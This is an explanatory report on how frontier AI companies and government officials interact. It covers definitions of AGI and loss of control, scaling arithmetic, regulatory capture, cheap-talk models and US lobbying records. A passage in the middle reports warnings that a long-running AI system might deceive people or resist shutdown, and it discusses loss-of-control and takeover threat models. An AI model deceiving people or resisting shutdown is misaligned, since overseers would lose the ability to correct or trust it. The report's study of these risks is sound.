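# Ties between technology companies and government officials, and what officials understand about AGI

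## AGI, scaling, and what it would mean for officials to understand them

Governments make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that depend on facts few people in government can check. An official deciding whether to require safety tests before a new model goes on sale needs to know what the model can do, what the next one will be able to do and when it will be released. The people who know the most about these questions work for frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These firms sell the models, so the official's decision can earn or lose them a great deal of money.

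IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), a news agency story, relays a report that Washington relies more and more on private firms to assess and control powerful AI systems. Economists would call the gap in knowledge between officials and these firms an information asymmetry. It brings a risk of regulatory capture, meaning policy that comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Officials face both problems with banks and drug makers too. But several AI companies say they are trying to build a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and it is far from obvious that the officials who deal with them understand this.

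### Definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Oliver Stephenson, a policy researcher, gave a similar definition to a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025, where about 80 people from government, industry and research discussed AGI. His paper appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). He adds that such a system could learn, work across fields and carry out AI research.

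Other definitions use different criteria. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten areas such as reasoning and memory. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI by a profit figure of $100 billion. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term".

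Two honest experts can therefore give an official opposite answers about whether AGI has arrived. Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that frontier language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, but *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* disputes this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that whoever claims to have built AGI often also picks the test, and can engineer the result by choosing the tasks. A company that wanted to delay the announcement could presumably choose tasks its system would fail.

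Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In late September 2026, President Trump gave the word a second meaning in Washington by ordering federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever they had written AI. He gave the phrase the definition of AI already in US law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Software that flags suspicious tax returns is Super Intelligence in this sense. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same web page. Representative Ted Lieu, who took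 part in the Capitol forum, said Congress would keep the phrase for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". So when a US official talks about super intelligence in late 2026, a listener can't tell from the phrase alone whether the official means machines that outdo people or AI in general.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction, with people unable to correct or stop them. Here too the definitions diverge. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared those in use and found disagreement over how capable the system must be and whether people could ever regain control. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts a system that "operates beyond the scope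 intended by human designers or operators", which on a literal reading covers plenty of ordinary software faults. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

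Two legislators may both say they worry about loss of control when one means a misbehaving AI office assistant and the other means human extinction.

### Two senses of "scalable"

Scalable AGI is AGI that becomes more capable with more computing power and data, and that its owner can copy and run in many instances at once. The word "scalable" covers two separate properties, so people can easily understand one and miss the other.

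Developers train a model by performing an enormous number of arithmetic operations on a large amount of data. Researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as the data and operations increase, a pattern called scaling laws. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

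People disagree about how far scaling will go. Sceptics expect diminishing returns, with smaller improvements from each larger and more expensive system. The AI Now Institute cites an early 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up the methods used at the time was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates all the models of 2026, so it should not carry much weight now.

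A trained model is, in effect, a very large file of numbers. Its owner can load the file onto as many machines as are available, and every instance has the same skills immediately, whereas a surgeon's skills can't be copied into other people. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many": a developer may use tens of thousands of chips to train a model and only a few dozen to run one instance of it.

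The two properties also multiply each other, according to Epoch AI's analysis. Let T be the computing power a company uses to train a model and I the computing power it uses to run it. Running twice as many copies should double the output, so output is proportional to I. Using ten times more computing power for training also lets the company get the same output with 10^c times less computing power for running the model, so output is proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1 and the company doubles both T and I, output quadruples, because the company has twice the computing power for running copies and gets twice as much output from each unit of it.

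The trade-off holds only within a limited range, typically a few powers of ten. The calculation also leaves out prices, which would fall if output surged. Still, within that range, doubling the machines more than doubles the work done, so an official who thinks of a data centre as an ordinary factory will underestimate its output.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains an AGI. Every input below is an assumption.

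Assume the training run takes 10^27 operations, about twice the largest known run, and lasts 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the machines perform

10^27 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second.

Assume also that one running copy of the finished model needs 10^15 operations per second, a figure some researchers use for the human brain. The same machines can then run

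(1.16 × 10^20) ÷ 10^15 ≈ 116,000 copies

at once, beginning the day training ends. If each copy works at human speed but never stops, it puts in 168 hours a week, against 40 for an employee. That makes the whole group equal to about 486,000 full-time workers.

The number of copies the company can run depends mostly on how much computing power each copy is assumed to need. It could run more than a million if each needs 10^14 operations per second, but only about 1,200 if each needs 10^17. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, gives a reason to expect a number nearer the lower end. If a model performs well because it uses more computing power on each task, each copy takes up more of the machines, so fewer can run at once. Memory and the links between chips also limit the number, which is why a November 2026 index by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*,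 compares hardware on those too.

The number could also be much higher. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run its models at about 10^25 operations a day, the same rate as in the example. Dividing that by the brain figure gave around 100,000 "digital workers". Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, then compared this with how fast people think and with the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length. This gave an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks GPT-5 could already do.

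With a range that wide, officials should not rely on any single figure. The mechanism is more reliable than the figures. The machines needed to train such a system are enough to run a great many copies of it, so there would be no long period in which only one exists.

### What an official would need to grasp

Skilled labour could suddenly become abundant. A country takes decades to raise and educate 100,000 engineers, but the owner of a trained AGI could run that many copies with enough chips and electricity. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google with a million copies of its best engineers, including their judgment and unwritten know-how. This labour could also be cheap. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour's worth of debugging cost $50 to $100 from a person and $1 to $10 from GPT-5, for tasks GPT-5 could do. The first copies would not replace everybody,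 because even 7 million would be less than 1% of the world's workforce.

However, the copies in the example would outnumber the staff of the frontier AI companies by more than ten to one. Epoch AI puts that staff at about 10,000, not all of them researchers. If the copies designed a better model, and copies of that model designed the next one faster, progress would accelerate. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and one speaker at the Capitol forum defined AGI by it, as a system able to "automate the process of automation". The main doubt is whether bottlenecks would slow this process. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a machine that is running a copy can't train the next model at the same time.

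Loss of control is harder to dismiss if AI systems can be copied and can do AI research, because every copy has the same faults and the people in charge have less time to find them. Participants at the forum warned that a system pursuing a goal over long periods with little supervision might deceive people or resist shutdown if that helped it succeed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. But the evidence for these scenarios is still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for them and recommends continued monitoring as models become more autonomous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which takes the danger seriously, notes that people in AI policy often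 treat it as close to science fiction.

AGI could also give more power to whoever owns the machines. If machines supply the labour, their owners no longer have to persuade thousands of employees who might refuse or resign. Ownership is less concentrated than one might suppose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. But it also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to add capacity faster than the rest of the world in 2026. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all.

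As of December 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2025, the leading systems managed tasks of a little over two hours, and only half the time. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that AI is speeding up research and that experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

### Four levels of understanding

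It is possible to understand AGI in one way and not in another. Four levels are worth separating:

1. The official has heard of AGI.
2. The official thinks AGI plausible within years.
3. The official can state what it would imply for labour, AI research, human control and power.
4. The official acts on those implications.

An official's use of the term "super intelligence" is weak evidence that they understand it. Trump has said of super intelligence that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". These remarks don't show whether he expects machines that outdo people at nearly everything or just likes the name.

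An official can understand AGI well and still reject forecasts that it is coming. Staff at the AI Now Institute, for example, have studied the idea more closely than most legislators will, and they regard it as a vague sales argument that attracts investment and gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harms of present systems.

People who consider very powerful AI a serious prospect can still disagree about policy. The U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" to develop AGI in 2024, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. An official who does nothing could also be well informed and waiting on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too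 early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

Stephenson's paper for the forum shows why the forecast still matters so much. A policymaker who expects AGI soon may want something like nuclear policy, with safety measures taken in advance and efforts to manage a race with rival states. One who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, will think about regulating particular industries and retraining workers. Published forecasts range from a few years to many decades, and officials trying to choose among them will often ask the companies.

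### Channels of contact

Companies and officials reach each other in six main ways:

- Executives and their staff meet ministers, legislators and civil servants; Stanciuc noted that the heads or founders of six technology companies had signed the copy of the Super Intelligence order that Trump posted online.
- Companies lobby, which means they pay employees or outside firms to argue for or against particular laws and rules.
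- Companies, executives and investors donate to candidates, parties and political committees.
- Governments sign contracts for AI systems, and so become customers of the firms they oversee.
- Governments appoint people from the industry, and officials leave for jobs in it, a two-way traffic that goes by the name of the revolving door.
- Companies brief officials in private about models and risks, and may let them examine a model before the public sees it.

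In June, Fortune (2026) reported on an order that lets the US government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Two months later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a process whose details were still largely confidential. Officials probably learn most about unreleased models in private briefings, and outsiders are least able to find out what companies tell officials there.

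## What an official can learn from a company with a stake in the answer

An official who hears about an unreleased model in a private briefing usually has no second source, so they have to judge how much of the briefing to believe. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for about fifty years, mostly in older industries, and they disagree about how contact with an industry affects officials. Some think officials come to serve the industry, while others think companies mainly help officials who already agree with them. Still others model such a briefing as advice from a biased expert and calculate how much of it a listener should believe.

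### Capture, with and without bribes

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law article that opposes most new laws aimed at particular technologies, gives the usual explanation, which is that a company has a lot at stake in a rule while each voter has very little. Suppose a rule brings five companies a combined $1 billion a year and costs each of 340 million Americans about $3. The companies will pay lobbyists and lawyers to keep it, but hardly anyone will write to Congress over $3.

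Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research defines regulatory capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that should control them. The broad definition would include a company that talks officials into a good law, so it isn't much use for spotting a problem.

Classic regulatory capture leaves evidence that an investigator can search for, such as receipts and bank transfers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a federal investigation found that the US offshore drilling regulator had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies it oversaw, according to Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026).

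James Kwak, a law professor writing about the 2008 financial crisis, described a kind of influence that leaves no financial record, which he called cultural capture. Honest officials adopt an industry's outlook because they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. An official who admires the engineers at a frontier AI company may give their opinions extra weight without noticing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a similar point, that capture often arises "almost sociologically", through ordinary dealings between regulators and firms. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, and cultural capture through status came up in seven of the interviews.

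Cultural capture is hard to prove. An official who agrees with OpenAI after a year of meetings may have absorbed its outlook or learned something true. To tell which, one would need to know what the official would have believed without the meetings, or who is right about AGI. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) points out that civil society groups and academics can also capture regulation, so an official who spends every week with AI safety researchers could absorb their outlook too.

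### Why AI is prone to capture

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Dickinson cites Metcalf for three features that make the industry susceptible: rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources in a few firms. These features reinforce one another because rules about fast-moving technology go out of date quickly, so an agency must keep asking for advice that only employees of a handful of rich companies can give.

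Hiring experts would close only one of the two gaps Dickinson identifies in officials' knowledge. Agencies struggle to recruit people who understand machine learning, and even those people won't know how users behave or how a company weighs one risk against another. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, warns of "informational capture" because some of the necessary understanding may exist only close to frontier developers.

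A safety rule shaped to favor the companies it regulates could look reasonable. Dickinson describes large firms offering their own procedures to regulators as "best practices", knowing that rivals with less money or a different design will struggle to comply. His example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it hurriedly to avoid a stricter ballot initiative, and relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law burdened everyone, but the largest firms could absorb the cost most easily.

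Ball argues against the obvious remedy, a strong central regulator with its own experts, because interest groups would try to capture it. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, which together are far more powerful in American politics than the AI firms were when he wrote. A single agency with authority over AI would give them one place to apply pressure. Lawyers, for instance, might lobby for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to check any legal advice from an AI system. Ball adds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, though he concedes that they have exploited existing rules very well. He would rather have government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits. But those bodies would need the developers as customers, which looks like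 another opening for capture, so Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing for business by lowering their standards.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) comes close to recommending the opposite. He argues that officials learn which rules AI needs mostly by watching people use it, but that this use also makes the industry politically stronger. By the time officials know which rules are needed, they may be unable to adopt them. One of his suggestions is to create a dedicated agency early, before the industry is strong enough to shape it, and he asks how finance might look if the US consumer finance agency had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. AI companies are much larger now than in April 2025, when Callander wrote, so by his argument the easiest time to create such an agency has probably passed.

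### Lobbying as help for allies

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed in 2006 that lobbyists mostly don't change minds. A legislator cares about many issues but has time and staff for only a few. A lobbyist picks a legislator who already agrees and supplies research, draft text and news of how colleagues will vote. Hall and Deardorff call this a legislative subsidy. Work on that issue then takes less of the legislator's own time and staff, so the legislator does more of it.

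Suppose a senator already wants faster permits for data centres, but an amendment would take her staff 40 hours and they have 10 to spare this week. If a company's lawyers send a good draft that takes 10 hours to check, she submits the amendment this week, though her opinion hasn't changed. A colleague who worries about children using chatbots may get the same kind of help from a charity, but less of it if the charity has less money.

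The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which would be strange if their job was persuasion. It also makes records of contact harder to interpret. If an AI company held fifty meetings with sympathetic legislators, the meetings may have won them over, as capture theory suggests, or they may have taken place because the legislators were already sympathetic. A researcher could learn more by checking what the legislators thought before the first meeting.

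The subsidy theory probably explains less about lobbying on AGI than about lobbying on taxes or farming, because it assumes that a legislator already has a view. Many officials are still forming a view on AGI, and the information may matter more to them than the free labour.

### Advice from a biased expert

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much an expert can tell a decision maker when the two want slightly different things. Their model covers "cheap talk", which means statements that the expert can make without expense or effort and that the listener can't check. *Signalling*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, compares the situation to buying a car from a third cousin, who cares about you but also about the money.

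Suppose an official must decide how much AI computing capacity the government should buy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount, x, depends on how capable next year's models will be. The company knows x. The official knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the official buys an amount a, the losses are

- (a − x)² for the official, who wants to buy exactly x
- (a − x − b)² for the company, which wants the official to buy b more than that.

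Suppose b = 0.1. If the official believed any number the company gave, a company that knew x was 0.5 would report 0.6. The official would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, so the company would report 0.7, and so on. Exact numbers therefore can't be credible, but vague statements can, because exaggerating one means moving up a whole step, which may push the official further than the company wants.

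Let the company choose between two messages, "x is below t" and "x is above t". The official does best by buying the middle of whichever range the company names, which is t/2 for the low message and (1 + t)/2 for the high one. For both messages to be honest, a company that knows x is exactly t must not care which one it sends. Its ideal purchase, t + 0.1, must then lie halfway between the two amounts:

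t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 0.3.

The official buys 0.15 after hearing "below 0.3" and 0.65 after hearing "above 0.3". If x is 0.2, the company wants the official to buy 0.3. The company truthfully says "below 0.3", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

More messages would tell the official more, but each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it, which limits how many can fit. With N messages, the lowest range has length (1 − 2N(N−1)b)/N, which is positive only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.1, 2N(N−1)b is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so there can be at most two messages.

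The official's remaining uncertainty is the variance of x after hearing the message. A range of length L has variance L²/12, so before the meeting the variance is 1/12, or 0.083. Afterwards it averages

0.3 × (0.3²/12) + 0.7 × (0.7²/12) ≈ 0.031.

The company's advice has removed 63% of the uncertainty, which is a lot for an adviser whom nobody can check. The same calculation for other biases gives:

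| Bias b | Most messages the official can believe | Remaining variance | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, the official gains nothing from meeting the company. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course in economic theory, adds that talk can fail however small the bias is. If the official ignores everything the company says, the company has no reason to say anything informative, which can make the official right to ignore it.

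The company loses from this too. With b = 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 if the official believes the two messages and 0.093 if the official believes nothing. Before it learns x, the company would be better off if the official could trust it more, so even a self-interested company has some reason to welcome outside checks.

Real advisers seem to reveal more than the theory allows. Laboratory studies have found this in people, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found it in AI. The study put eight language models in the company's position and recorded about 39,500 messages. In the standard version of the task, the models mostly reported the true value plus their bias, b. At b = 0.12, they conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as the theory's best case. A listener who knows b can subtract it to recover the true value, but officials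 rarely know it.

Another assumption of the model is that the adviser already has the facts. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei 2015) instead describes an adviser who first decides what to find out, at a cost, and then passes on everything it has learned. An AI company in that position could answer every question honestly and still mislead an official if it had never run the test that would have produced bad news. So officials should ask what a company found and which tests it chose not to run.

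An adviser may also want the same decision whatever the truth is. A company that wants every model approved can't credibly tell an official whether to approve one, but it may still be believable when it compares two things. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products of unknown quality and wants the buyer to take either. By saying which is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains as well. An official might learn little by asking an AI company whether its models are dangerous, and more by asking whether inspectors should look first at hacking or at biology. This works only if the company doesn't mind which area they examine first.

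### A second adviser, or a claim someone can check

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, showed that an official with a biased adviser gains from adding a second only if the second leans the other way. Suppose a company that wants the government to buy more reports 0.6 when the truth is 0.5. An expert who wants the government to buy less has a reason to object, but one who also wants it to buy more will let the claim stand. The official then learns nothing extra from the second adviser, even though both know the truth. In the version published as *A model of expertise* (2001), the official can learn the full truth if opposed experts debate at length and can rebut each other.

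A Senate panel with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may therefore tell senators no more than a single executive would on any question where all three want the same answer, such as whether data centres should get public support. Adding a critic from a group like the AI Now Institute would help more, unless the critic held an extreme position. Krishna and Morgan also found that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". An official learns nothing about the evidence from someone who would demand a ban, or oppose every rule, whatever it showed.

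Competition between companies may not help either. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), which gives AGI as an example, models a regulator deciding whether to approve a new technology. New firms earn nothing unless she approves it, so they recommend approval if they expect to profit, and she learns little from them. An established firm has a business to lose, so when it recommends approval, she can infer that the technology is good. But it does so only if it expects to win the new market itself. The more competitors there are, the less likely it is to win and the more often it keeps quiet about a good technology. An established firm can also frighten a regulator. In the 1930s the radio company RCA warned US regulators that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television, and FM was held back for more than a decade.

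By this logic, officials might learn more about AGI from Google, which has a large older business to protect, than from a company with little to sell except AI. Callander's later essay is more hopeful about a politically divided industry, because its members may reveal what they know in order to win over officials.

Being able to check companies' claims changes an official's problem more than adding advisers does. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that if a company can withhold facts but can't lie about them, a sceptical official can work out what it is withholding. Suppose a safety test gives each company a score from 1 to 10, which it can publish or keep private. If every company kept quiet, officials would assume the average, 5.5, so every company with 6 or more would publish. Officials would then expect a silent company to have about 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish too.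 This continues until only companies with a score of 1 stay silent. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a less sceptical official can still learn the truth from parties with opposed interests, because each publishes whatever helps its side.

The argument holds only if officials know that the test exists and that the company has run it, and for an unreleased model they often know neither.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most real statements fall between checkable facts and cheap talk. Duke University's *Cheap talk models* (2025), a lecture on company reporting, contrasts two kinds of statement. Listed firms file notices after major events, which outsiders can more or less verify. Managers also forecast earnings, and the law partly shields those forecasts from lawsuits. A model's score on a test that a government laboratory can repeat is like the notice, while "AGI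 within three years" is like the forecast. Legislators hear the second kind of claim more often.

### Which way AI companies lean

In Sobel and Crawford's model, the official knows the direction and size of the adviser's bias. With AI companies, the direction changes from claim to claim. A company that says AGI is close may attract investors and defence contracts, but it may also persuade legislators to require a licence. If it says its current models are safe, it can sell them more easily and may escape some legal duties. It can also gain by calling a rival dangerous. In March 2025, according to Dickinson, OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek to the White House science office as "state-controlled" and recommended a ban on its models. Officials could reasonably share the concern and still take into account that it came from a competitor.

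The same company can both emphasize and play down the risks of AI. OpenAI's leaders warned publicly about catastrophic AI, but the company lobbied in Europe against classifying its GPT models as "high risk", according to the LessWrong essay *reverse regulatory capture*. The two positions are compatible, since present models could be fairly safe and future ones very dangerous. They also suit a company that would like light rules now and strict ones later.

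Companies' interests also differ from one another. Ball notes that developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, often can't monitor what people do with them. A rule that requires monitoring would therefore hurt these developers much more than it would hurt companies that run their models on their own servers. This gives developers who publish weights a reason to understate misuse, and gives companies that run their own models a reason to overstate it.

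An official can't adjust everything the industry says downward by the same amount. If the official doesn't know whether a company is exaggerating or minimising, that adjustment could make the estimate worse.

### Two readings of a company's warning

AI companies say publicly that their own product might cause a catastrophe, which few other industries do. People draw opposite conclusions from these warnings.

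Cynics see companies' warnings about dangerous AI as a sales pitch. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for beginners, includes the joke that anyone would be tempted to try a chatbot "so powerful that it might wipe out humanity". Warning about a future system requires almost nothing of a company today and makes it look responsible. The warning can also support rules that the company already meets and its rivals don't. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies an old theory about American alcohol laws, in which Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for bans on Sunday sales and bootleggers quietly benefited from the lack of legal competition. On this view, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and they are useful to large companies because they are sincere. Goanta and colleagues likewise describe technology executives who warn regulators of catastrophe while proposing solutions that suit the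 industry. Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harms that people could sue over now.

The opposing view is that a company ordinarily has good reason not to issue warnings, because they give lawyers material for lawsuits and legislators a case for licensing or a ban, and they may scare customers away. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that hurt the person who makes them, and the biased-adviser model gives a reason to do the same. In the worked example, the company wants a higher purchase, but its most precise credible message supports a lower one. "Below 0.3" covers a range less than half as wide as "above 0.3". Wolitzky also finds it natural that an adviser who leans upwards can credibly "confess" to the lowest value. Researchers with no company to promote have signed the same open letters as the executives. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*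 adds that some challengers to the big firms also want government to step in, which would be odd if the rules existed only to protect the big firms.

The disagreement is about how often a company would give a false warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model is seriously dangerous, and that the company would warn 90% of the time if it were. If warnings are good for business, the company might also warn 60% of the time when the model is harmless. A warning should then raise the official's estimate only to 27%. If false warnings would hurt the company and it would issue one just 10% of the time, a warning should raise the estimate to 69%. These figures are invented, but they show how two sensible officials can hear the same warning and reach very different conclusions.

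An official can better judge a company's warning by asking what the company wants done about the danger. A warning of catastrophe is weak evidence if the company asks for a licensing requirement it could easily meet. The warning would be harder to dismiss as self-serving if the company described a specific fault in its own model, let a government laboratory reproduce it, and accepted legal liability for any damage the fault caused.

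## Records of meetings, lobbying, political money and contracts

An outsider can start with public registers to find out what an AI company wants from government. US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report each quarter what they spent and which subjects they raised. Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings, the European Union keeps a register of lobby groups, and US campaign committees disclose most of their donors. These records are the firmest evidence of contact between AI companies and officials. But each figure depends on a counting rule, and some widely quoted figures cover more or less than a reader would expect.

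### What a US lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company reports its lobbying costs each quarter on a standard form, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the government bodies its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names. The form has no space for which officials the lobbyists met, how often they met, or what anyone said.

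Companies' lobbying reports vary widely in detail. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives a cost of $890,000 and describes one set of subjects as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 names more than a dozen bills, on subjects from chip exports to children's online safety, and lists both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

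The campaign group Issue One adds up these reports every quarter. The table gives its figures for the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars. The January to March figures come from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, which reprints Issue One's count, and the April to June figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

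| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With other technology companies and two trade associations, the total for the half-year was $41.8 million, 10% more than a year earlier. (A subheading on Issue One's page assigns the whole sum to April to June, which would double the pace.)

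Meta spends the most on lobbying, but its spending isn't growing. It reported $26.29 million for 2025. According to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. That brings its nine-month total to about $19 million, slightly below the 2025 rate. Lobbying spending also did not rise at every technology company as AI advanced. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2024, and the chip makers Intel and Qualcomm cut their budgets substantially.

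Lobbying spending has grown fastest at the newer AI companies. Anthropic's first report, for early 2024, showed $100,000, according to LegiList, a website that republishes the filings. In April to June 2026, the company spent almost twenty times as much. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI together still made up only about a sixth of the six companies' spending in the April to June quarter.

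### Three ways to miscount

The same lobbying money can appear in two reports. If Anthropic pays an outside firm to lobby, the firm reports the fee as income, and Anthropic should include it in its own reported costs. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* therefore counts only the larger of the two figures for each organisation and year. By this method, US federal lobbying totalled $5.33 billion in 2025. Adding both figures together would give over $800 million more.

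*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter. This implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but the companies' own figures for those months add up to $4.4 million. The difference may be because POGO added outside lobbying firms' fees to the companies' figures. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total, provided that POGO counted both quarters the same way.

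A second problem is that a company's total covers everything it lobbies about. Meta's figure, for instance, includes its work on child-safety bills, and nobody outside Meta can separate out the part that concerns AI. Bloomberg Government tried to isolate AI by counting what lobbying firms earned from AI-related work. Its total was almost $130 million for 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. A count of firms' earnings would leave out lobbyists employed directly by companies, so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table.

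The third trap is in counts of people. The most quoted count comes from the consumer group Public Citizen, whose *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists active in 2025, or 26%, worked on AI, up from 11% in 2022. It included anyone whose reports mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once during the year, so a lobbyist who spent the year on tax and listed AI once counts the same as one who worked only on AI. Intuit, best known for tax software, had 51 such lobbyists, more than Amazon's 48. The count also misses people, such as a lobbyist who worked on a data centre but reported the subject only as "energy infrastructure".

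The figure is still a useful measure of how widely AI has spread through Washington lobbying. The number of clients reporting work on AI rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025, and they came from health care, media, finance and defence as well as technology. Many have interests opposed to those of the AI companies. These clients are roughly the coalition Ball feared would take over a central AI regulator.

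However, the clients are mostly businesses. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. So a congressional office can easily get a second opinion on AI from another industry, but less easily from someone without a commercial interest.

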